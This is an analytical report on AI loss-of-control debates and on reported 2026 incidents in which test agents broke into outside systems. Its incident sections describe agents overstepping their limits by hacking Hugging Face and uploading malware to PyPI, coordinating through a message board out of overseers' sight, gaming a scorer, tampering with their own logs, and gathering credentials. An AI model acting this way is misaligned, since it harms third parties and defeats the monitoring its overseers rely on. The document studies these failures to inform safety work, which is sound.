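A slow problem gives people time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 forum post, argues that most of the work can wait because people will understand the danger much better once it starts to unfold, and will have strong reasons to fix it and powerful AI to help them. That would be good advice if solutions stayed equally easy. But in the ministry, a law requiring at least 500 trained officers is easy to meet at the second stage, while at the fourth the ministry would need more than four years to comply.

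*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe forces that make matters worse but neglect those that counter them. Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition, because people organize, form coalitions and fight over new technology. Kulveit et al. do consider resistance but expect competitive pressure to overcome it, and history gives little support for treating that outcome as certain. If Jedlička is right, a quiet loss of control is less likely, but the future is not much safer, because the mere expectation of very advanced AI could still cause major social conflict.

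Ownership and voting rights could also outlast people's usefulness. The law usually protects a person's home and savings, even though any one person is far weaker than everyone else put together. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from citizens' labour. But Norway still needs its people to work, and the judges and police who protect pensioners are people who expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet tested whether such rights last when the state needs hardly anyone. Owning an AI also gives people control only if they can tell whether it has done what they wanted. Christiano gives the example of investors whose advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is changing the world.

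The most practical obstacle at present is that AI makes too many mistakes. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, notes that an agent with an 80 percent chance of success on each attempt has only a 41 percent chance of succeeding four times in a row. On a test of real tax work, the best models got a task right 78 percent of the time on one attempt, but five times in a row only 29 percent of the time. He also cites a survey of agent builders, in which 68 percent of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a human intervened.

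Skorburg thinks this unreliability makes a sudden takeover unlikely for now, since an AI would have to carry out a difficult plan for months without a serious slip. But he expects organizations to make AI reliable mostly by rebuilding human work around it, and he worries most about handovers that people can't easily reverse. In the meantime, AI mistakes help keep people in practice. In Park and colleagues' model, periodic AI failures leave people with 2.7 times as much skill. The ministry would be most exposed once its AI was good enough for it to dismiss the officers, but still unreliable enough that it might need them back.

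### Attempts to measure dependence

The largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at effects on individuals. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for cases in which Claude might distort a person's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among conversations on which users had sent feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may be because different people were sending feedback. Users rated conversations containing such cases more highly than average, so training an AI on users' approval could make the problem worse.

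These figures provide little evidence about institutions. Sharma and colleagues deliberately don't count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values, so an officer who had forgotten how to assess a claim might not appear in their data.

Volunteers have begun to collect broader figures on the website *Tracking AI Influence*, which covers the economy, culture and government. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, explains that such figures are hard to interpret because heavy use of AI can give people more power as well as less. The ministry's AI works on all 500,000 claims at both the first stage and the fourth, so a graph of AI use would stay flat while the ministry lost its ability to do without the AI.

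Kulveit and colleagues come closer when they suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, recommends tracking how many of the participants whose agreement settles a decision are human. It also recommends that organizations check whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. The ministry could do this by counting its trained officers every year and switching the AI off for a week to see how many claims they can decide.

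## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor expect ordinary firms, regulators and professions to keep people in charge, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people out of one decision after another. Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but slowly enough for people to adapt.

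In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) correct readers who took "normal" to mean mundane or predictable. They found it strange that interest in their view surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, because the view does not depend on AI being weak. They expect AI to become increasingly capable, but they doubt that greater capability will give it more power.

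### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but have far more power because of better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI from gaining power, whereas people who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough machine will gain it whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving it good aims.

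A new version of the hospital's dosing system might know more pharmacology than every doctor on the ward, but it has no more power than the old one if it can still only suggest doses within a fixed limit. It gains power when someone lets it order drugs or change the limit. Pinker makes a similar point with his "impotent brain in a vat," but Narayanan and Kapoor say much more about how to limit an AI's power.

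They also deny that AI can be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who are using AI. Chess is an exception, since a human working with a chess program can do little better than play its moves, but they expect few important tasks to be like chess. Where machines must act faster than people, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part and leave the rest to humans. This forecast matters a great deal because, in any field that does turn out like chess, the person who approves each move will have little influence on the outcome, even with the authority to reject it.

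### Why they expect adoption to be slow

A better AI method changes little until companies build products with it and customers reorganize their work around those products. Electricity hardly affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures are now old, but widespread use of a tool still doesn't mean that people depend on it.

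Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier examined about 50 kinds of software that predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime, and most used decades-old statistical methods. Complex models are hard to test. For example, Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis.

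The sepsis tool gives hospitals a good reason to adopt AI slowly, but it reached patients before anyone found the fault, so hospitals aren't always slow enough. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a system must succeed at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would not be trusted with another task. Waymo worked this way, starting in a few easy suburbs. Skorburg points out that companies have done the opposite with today's agents, releasing them to the public while their reliability lags far behind their capabilities.

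Slow adoption on average also does not rule out a fast disaster somewhere. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan published in April 2025, Cotra observes that AI takes a long time to reach the most conservative hospital or law firm. She is more interested in where the first explosive consequences will occur, especially from harmful uses, which no regulator or cautious customer slows down.

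### Many ways to keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of the two safeguards people mention most. They argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests often fails because harm depends on context. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will use it for marketing or phishing. They consider requiring a person to approve every action no better, because either the reviewer approves actions without checking them or the company loses business to a rival that skips the step.

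They prefer methods from engineering and computer security. An agent should have access only to what its task requires. Its actions should be reversible where possible, and it should default to a safe state if it malfunctions. After automated trading contributed to the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. A hospital could similarly set its dosing system to stop and call a doctor after three unusual doses in an hour.

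They expect the market to encourage such measures, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Among driverless car companies, Waymo was careful and prospered, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. They want regulation where market incentives are too weak. Steamboat operators and meatpackers once competed by neglecting safety, until rules made them bear more of the cost.

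Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample. Social media companies also competed at the expense of safety, but regulators acted slowly, partly because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than a crash to a car. The essay also leaves out military AI, which Cotra and Steckler both regard as central. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in ordinary institutions therefore applies best to civilian products that cause visible harm.

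### Planning without a single enemy

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, in the unusual sense that the true risk of a machine takeover may be zero and research could help to find out. They see it as similar to the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement today can reveal whether one will happen.

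But unlike an asteroid, an AI might behave differently when it is being watched. If Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn, further observations of good behavior might not show whether an AI is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deception is an engineering problem, that researchers can examine a system's internals as well as its behavior, and that better AI will also help detect deception.

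"AI as Normal Technology" argues that governments should plan for harms that don't require an AI takeover, including accidents, terrorism, mass surveillance and growing inequality. It rejects policy based on estimates of the chance of doom, because there are no comparable past events or precise models from which to calculate it. It instead recommends resilience, which it defines, following the governance scholars Marchant and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". This involves acting before a disaster to reduce the damage, through measures that are useful whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence. Examples include setting up early warning systems, protecting whistleblowers and helping software developers use AI to find flaws before attackers do.

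Resilience can also make emergency measures usable. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* explains that containing an AI may require shutting down critical infrastructure, which can itself do serious harm. A government might hesitate until it was too late if the only way to stop a runaway agent was to cut off a region's hospitals. It can act sooner if the hospitals can run for a week without the network.

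This kind of planning also relies less on forecasts than postponing the problem does. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepted that superintelligence could be extremely dangerous but argued that other AI harms were more urgent. It found "not a shred of evidence" that agents were close to doing AI research even as well as a human technician. Within about a year and a half, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

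The two ways of planning lead to different answers about who should have powerful AI. If superintelligence is the danger, it makes sense to confine advanced systems to a few places that governments can watch, as Aguirre's caps on computation would. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation and think it would be almost impossible to enforce. It would also make people depend too heavily on a few models. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in one dominant AI model could likewise affect every product built on it. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour more competition and openly released models, but admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They therefore advise governments to be ready to change course, which would be difficult once millions of people had downloaded a model.

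Critics also object that the essay describes what its authors regard as the median outcome. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) suggests that AI may be governable in its median effects but singular in its "tail risks", or unlikely extremes. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies, though its author thinks the essay's policy conclusions may still be right. Planning has to consider the extremes, just as people buy fire insurance even though a fire is unlikely in any given year. Resilience helps with some extremes, but not with a disaster that leaves nobody able to recover.

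### What changed in September 2026

In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress inside laboratories mattered less. They revised their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), after agents under test broke into outside companies' computers, and admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. Cautious customers, professional habits and most product rules take effect only when someone tries to use or sell a system, so they do not slow an agent that escapes from a test.

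They also conceded that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They judged that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI did not use them adequately. LeCun had also called the incidents preventable. The concession is serious for a theory that relies on ordinary incentives to make companies careful, because OpenAI had the money, the expertise and a reputation to protect.

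Finally, they concede that they underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They now consider cyberattacks an urgent risk because AI agents can carry them out on their own.

In 2025, Narayanan told Cotra that evidence of AI shifting the balance in cybersecurity towards attackers could convince him that some level of capability was too dangerous to develop, but that he saw no such evidence in any field. Kapoor and Narayanan now consider such a shift plausible, though not certain, and think there is enough evidence to justify urgent action to help defenders.

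In their new proposals, Kapoor and Narayanan still rely on institutions but expect more from them. They argue that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. They also want researchers to develop better ways to control capable agents, engineers to turn existing research into usable tools, and companies to change how they are run so that staff use those tools. They see standards for how AI companies govern themselves as an important way to pace development. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up with capability if people invest enough in it.

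### The continuity hypothesis

Kapoor and Narayanan maintain that dangers become visible while they are still modest, an idea they call the continuity hypothesis. They think the incidents support it, because the agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm, and the agents were bad at hiding what they did. Even the little harm the agents caused provoked a fierce reaction.

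Narayanan gave Cotra several reasons to expect warning signs before AI becomes dangerous. He thought progress would probably be continuous by default, and that people could help make it so by measuring the right things. He also argued that if we don't require some continuous sign of danger, we can justify almost any precaution, including preparing for aliens to land tomorrow. That is a reasonable concern about policymaking, but it isn't evidence that there will be warning signs.

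His most practical argument is that small failures build something like an immune system. He would assume that every model can escape and copy itself, and let defenders learn from the weak ones that do. If governments instead keep all models contained and the containment fails, the first escaped model anyone has to deal with may be a very strong one.

The incidents are good evidence that some agents are caught early, but nobody can count the agents that hide successfully. The detected cases therefore can't show that misbehaving agents are usually careless. Still, a catastrophe caused by a hidden agent would have been hard to miss, so the evidence does weigh against the idea that serious harm comes without any warning.

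How much use a warning is depends on how fast the danger grows. Suppose the worst harm that agents can do doubles every d months. If h is the harm at which people first notice the problem and H is the harm that would be catastrophic, the time left to respond is

T = d × log₂(H/h)

If people notice the harm when it reaches a thousandth of the catastrophic level, about ten doublings remain. That gives them five years if harm doubles every six months, but only two and a half years if it doubles every three months. Defences that take three years to build would be ready in time only at the slower rate, even though harm grows smoothly in both cases. If agents hid well enough that people noticed the harm only at an eighth of the catastrophic level, even the slower rate would leave 18 months.

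Cotra worries that the public will get little warning, because AI companies may use their best systems mainly to develop better AI and leave other applications until later. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely because he expects much of the learning to require real customers. But he said his views would change substantially if AI systems inside these companies were rapidly taking over broad decisions, including those about purchasing and moving large sums of money. Both want companies to disclose more about how they use AI internally.

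### Is a rogue agent a catastrophe in itself?

Many alignment researchers saw the incidents as a sign that AI's aims are going wrong and that agents will become harder to correct as they learn to reason covertly. Kapoor and Narayanan see them mainly as security failures. They say AI safety researchers treat a rogue agent as "inherently catastrophic" because those researchers assume it would bring an endless list of risks. Kapoor and Narayanan would ask what the agent could do and defend against that, whether it is a cyberattack, help with a biological weapon, or the misuse of military AI, which they had left out in 2025.

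On this view, the danger from an escaped AI agent depends on what weapons and targets it can reach. Laboratories that sell DNA, for example, can check what customers order, whether the customer is a terrorist, a careless student or a machine. These checks work even if nobody knows who is attacking or why, and officials can test whether they work, while nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI's aims are good.

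The best reply is that an agent pursuing a goal can look for whatever harm the defenders forgot. If there are ten routes to a disaster, and defenders block nine of them 99 percent of the time but overlook the tenth, an accident equally likely to take any route gets through about 11 percent of the time. An agent that searches all ten will find the open one. MIRI would add that no human list could be complete against a superintelligence.

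In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that agents that are safe individually often fail to be safe as a group, which is a reason to expect safety gaps even with today's systems. In one case, hackers split an attack into pieces and gave them to separate agents, which got around safeguards that might have stopped a single agent from doing the whole job. A company that tested each agent on its own could miss this. Cotra raised the related concern that AIs used to defend against other AIs might cooperate with them instead.

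This objection applies less to Kapoor and Narayanan than their emphasis on specific risks suggests. Limited access, monitoring and automatic shutdown restrict an agent whatever harm it might attempt, including harms nobody has listed, though these controls can also fail. The practical disagreement with alignment researchers is therefore partly about how to spend money. Kapoor and Narayanan think an extra dollar will do more good spent on control than on alignment, while someone who expects agents to outgrow their controls will want to spend it on shaping the agents' aims.

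### When a warning changes nothing

The continuity hypothesis is comforting only if people act on what they learn. Glyn Moody (2026) reports in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known for many months, without disclosing it, that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages. The danger was modest, as the hypothesis predicts, but others can't use such warnings to prepare if the company that discovers them doesn't share them.

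Publicity may not be enough either. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face became widely known, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), he was worried that companies were still racing although nobody knew how to control the systems safely. One researcher's resignation doesn't prove that the companies had failed to change, but Kapoor and Narayanan themselves distinguish a fierce public reaction from a change in how companies behave.

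The economist Joshua Gans had argued for letting AI develop until there was evidence of serious danger, and then acting firmly. In *It's worse* (2026), he concluded that the evidence had arrived much sooner than he had imagined, and that "we don't have good options for dealing with it".

In 2025, Cotra had asked Narayanan to consider a similar problem, a trial in which AI enabled random high school students to make smallpox. He hoped that earlier tests would reveal the danger gradually, and he preferred to control the necessary materials. But he could accept some kind of pause if the evidence was compelling and the pause would keep the ability from attackers. He said a pause could not do that if models that anyone could download were about as capable as the best closed ones. Cotra then asked whether it was worth preserving the option of restricting open models. Narayanan saw some value in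 that, but he doubted that a future risk justified restricting them now, and thought governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they tried.

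## Whether development and testing have caught the danger in time

In 2026 four AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. The careful-development argument relies on testing to expose dangerous faults before release, and none of these systems was a superintelligence, so the incidents are the best evidence so far on whether such testing works. The tests did expose faults the developers had not known about, but the harm happened during the tests, and the developers often learned of it days or months later.

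### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets software with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

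Many ExploitGym tasks can't be solved in the intended way, although the designers meant them to be. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents kept looking for other ways to complete the impossible tasks, whereas they could just solve the solvable ones.

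*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Two of the authors work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages in the store, and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

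The agents didn't need Hugging Face to find their flags, because within hours they had worked out a general method for producing the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, and concluded that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their looking for solutions. The difference matters because stealing solutions would be cheating on the test, but studying the scorer would be an attempt to defeat the means of catching cheats.

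The agents did limited damage. According to OpenAI, they took less than 13 hours to go from running commands in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

Cooperation between machines is one of the weakest assumptions in Karnofsky's scenario, and here it arose without anyone arranging it. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that would help the group, and one sent out hundreds of work assignments. But agents also complained that others ignored their requests to pause, and a few refused to take part because the attack was unethical. Another hesitated to run unauthorized code, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Nearly all of them ran on one model and were trying to pass the same test, so the incident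 is weak evidence about whether rival companies' systems would cooperate.

The agents also tampered with some of their own records. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined. All of these alterations were small, obvious trials, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. But people investigating an incident rely on the same records.

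### How OpenAI found out

The warning signs began two months earlier. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that left a note in the store on May 12, during training, asking others for a missing file. By May 26, agents were using the store to reach the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access. On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

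On July 4, the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. Staff then discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the store offline and rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. The managers in charge of the response did not realize how significant those messages were. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again.

People at OpenAI noticed the messages about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and discovered the break-in at the software store less than a week before it. They fixed that particular weakness and carried on. The careful-development argument assumes that developers who notice a dangerous fault will correct it, but this problem looked to them like a nuisance in the store. OpenAI is now drawing up clearer rules on when staff must pass on a concern and who can stop a run.

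Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI learned only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, when credentials they had collected matched ones that Hugging Face already knew an intruder had taken.

The investigation that led to this discovery began with a separate break-in at OpenAI. On July 19, agents under test exploited a publicly known software flaw, escaped the part of the system meant to confine them and moved through connected machines. In another run that day, agents based on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to become administrators of the store again. Agents gained full administrator control of a group of research computers, reached credentials for other internal services and opened connections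 that may have exposed part of the network to the internet. An alert about unusual credential use reached OpenAI's staff the same day. They stopped the tests and, early on July 20, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

The outside investigation did not check most of this. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions that left out the events of July 19, the earlier incidents in training and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the main model. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in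 the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI originally planned to have them on site for two days, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Cotra has said they discovered the tampering with records on their second-to-last day. They would probably have missed it if they had kept to the original schedule.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to re-examine its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three break-ins. In August the company found a fourth, from January, among transcripts that the first search had missed. All four happened during hacking exercises against fictional targets. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open.

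Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It recognized in its reasoning that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it lost access to its target, though it tried several times to abandon the task.

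Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that check new uploads. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the firm's live database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that its surroundings were simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

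In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It changed its mind in September. In its longer assessment, Anthropic concludes that the models discounted considerable evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. It regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude had written. It found no attempt at concealment and no coordination between agents.

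The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty setup can't account for that case. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

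### When a model takes its surroundings for a simulation

People who distrust testing usually worry that a model will behave better in a test than outside it. Mythos 5 seemed to have the opposite problem, because it justified harm on the grounds that nothing around it was real. Anthropic ran experiments to find out how much its behavior depended on that belief.

Mythos 5 could recognize signs of a real system, but seldom did so in the middle of its task. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results it had received during the incident from the computers it was using, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79 percent of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1 percent of its steps.

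The researchers then replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and added evidence that the internet was real. This raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent. But the model still acted outside its assigned environment in about 45 percent of replays, with or without the evidence. Only telling it outright that it had reached the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by its original route, and in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the upload instead.

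Reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch also helped, but not for long. The model stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40 percent of the time if the reminder came three steps earlier.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the rules, and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. The situation was in fact simulated, and the software running the exercise was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, so nobody knows how well these percentages carry over to real work.

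A little algebra shows how such beliefs can distort a test. Let b₁ be the share of test runs in which a model takes its surroundings for a simulation, and b₂ the share of real jobs in which it does. Let s be how often it does harm when it thinks it is in a simulation, and r how often when it does not. The rate of harm in tests then differs from the rate in real use by

(b₁ − b₂)(s − r)

Suppose that a model suspects it is in a simulation in 90 percent of tests and 10 percent of real jobs. If it does harm 40 percent of the time when it suspects a simulation and never otherwise, it will do harm in 36 percent of tests but only 4 percent of real jobs. If it instead does harm 40 percent of the time when it thinks the situation is real and never otherwise, it will do harm in 4 percent of tests and 36 percent of real jobs. Bostrom's treacherous turn is a case of the second kind. A developer who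 sees only the overall test result cannot tell which kind of model it has.

More realistic tests would reduce the error, and so would measuring s and r separately, as Anthropic tried to do by editing the evidence. But separate measurement is hard. In Anthropic's replays, the added evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote about its surroundings but barely changed its behavior, so its written beliefs were a poor guide to what it would do.

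The replays also undercut one of Anthropic's reasons for optimism in July, which was that its internal research model had stopped once it realized the target was real. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped only about 5.5 percent of the time. A tester who saw only the original run could have wrongly concluded that the model would reliably stop.

A simpler problem with capability tests is that evaluators are running out of hard tasks. Before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on its abilities, but could not establish one. METR judged from other evidence that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees with the company that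 the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Such a threshold gives little warning if people still disagree months later about whether a model crossed it.

### Bad security, bad aims or both

LeCun blamed the incidents on badly designed test environments, and Kapoor and Narayanan reached a similar view. Plenty of evidence supports this view. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI already had software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though this estimate may be generous, since the company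 has improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software surrounding its public chatbot could make models over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym tests.

If security was the whole problem, more care would have been enough, provided it included isolation, monitoring and a rule for stopping, all in place beforehand. The agents used flaws in the software store that nobody had known about, so OpenAI needed other barriers behind the one that failed, and trying harder to find every weakness would not have been enough.

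Even a hundredfold improvement may not be enough when there are so many agents. Imagine 20,000 of them, each with a 1 percent chance of starting something like the July message board. At least one is practically certain to do it. If safeguards cut the chance to 0.01 percent each, the chance that at least one does it is still about 86 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 0.86

The same safeguards would presumably also make other agents less likely to join in, and a message board is harmless if only one agent uses it. So the calculation overstates the danger of an attack, but it shows why a low rate of misconduct per agent does not guarantee safety.

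The rival explanation is that training had given the models bad aims. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced the cheating. Unauthorized communication between agents also increased. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's released models never attacked, but a version that researchers had trained to exploit scoring flaws attacked in 38 percent of runs.

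LeCun's claim that the agents were doing exactly what they had been asked to do is wrong about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had instructed the agents to use only the intended flaw, and agents recognized that the attack was out of bounds before they joined it. The claim fits Anthropic's incidents better, because the instructions there did not limit where the models could search for the flag.

If the models' aims were at fault, sealing the test environment would have prevented the break-ins without correcting those aims, which might have caused more damage later in another setting. More care in training could still have helped, but it is harder to know what care requires there. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One had practised on tasks that rewarded it for accepting that it could not succeed, and there was weak evidence that this made it lazy. The other did slightly worse on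 alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the more usable version and now considers that a mistake.

This case is awkward for the careful-development argument because Anthropic ran tests, looked at the results and made a defensible choice, which was also the one its customers would prefer. Its audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. But people also learned from the mistake. In a later experiment, more training of this kind reduced biased reasoning, and the newer models show less of it, though Anthropic never found a single root cause.

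The evidence best supports both explanations together, which is also how OpenAI and Anthropic now describe their own failures. In most of these incidents, the model had to be willing to break in and have a way out, so fixing either would have prevented the harm. Developers have fewer chances to stop such an attack after release than during a test, because customers give agents internet access on purpose, as the British testers did. Monitors and filters on released models can still block an attack, but developers can no longer rely on cutting the model off from the internet, so the model's own aims matter more.

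### Pinker's test

Pinker wrote in 2019 that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". That is no longer true on any ordinary reading of the phrase. On July 19, 2026, AI agents took administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers without permission. They did not control the company, and customers' data and products were unaffected.

He could fairly reply that the agents had no wish to rule anyone. Wijk and colleagues found agents working to pass a test, and nothing in their account suggests a human appetite for status or conquest. But a machine can lack that appetite and still try to take power. OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access, credentials and information because these might be useful to the group. This is power-seeking, and the aim of passing a test was enough to motivate it.

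Russell's coffee robot went wrong in much the same way, and LeCun answered that its designers only need to add a penalty for harming people. But OpenAI's agents already expected to fail if they broke the rules, and many responded by looking for ways to hide the breach from the scorer.

### What the warnings are worth

People who trust careful development can point out that all this came to light before anyone suffered grave harm. OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which led to further disclosures. Both companies changed their practices. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. When its monitors raise the most severe kind of alert, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

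How the incidents were discovered is less reassuring. Hugging Face caught the intruders before OpenAI knew about them. In Anthropic's case, the two affected organizations it could reach at first had noticed nothing, and the January break-in went undetected for about seven months. In March, METR (2026) had agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That was sensible to consider, but nobody knew then that an early version of the same model had already broken into outside systems.

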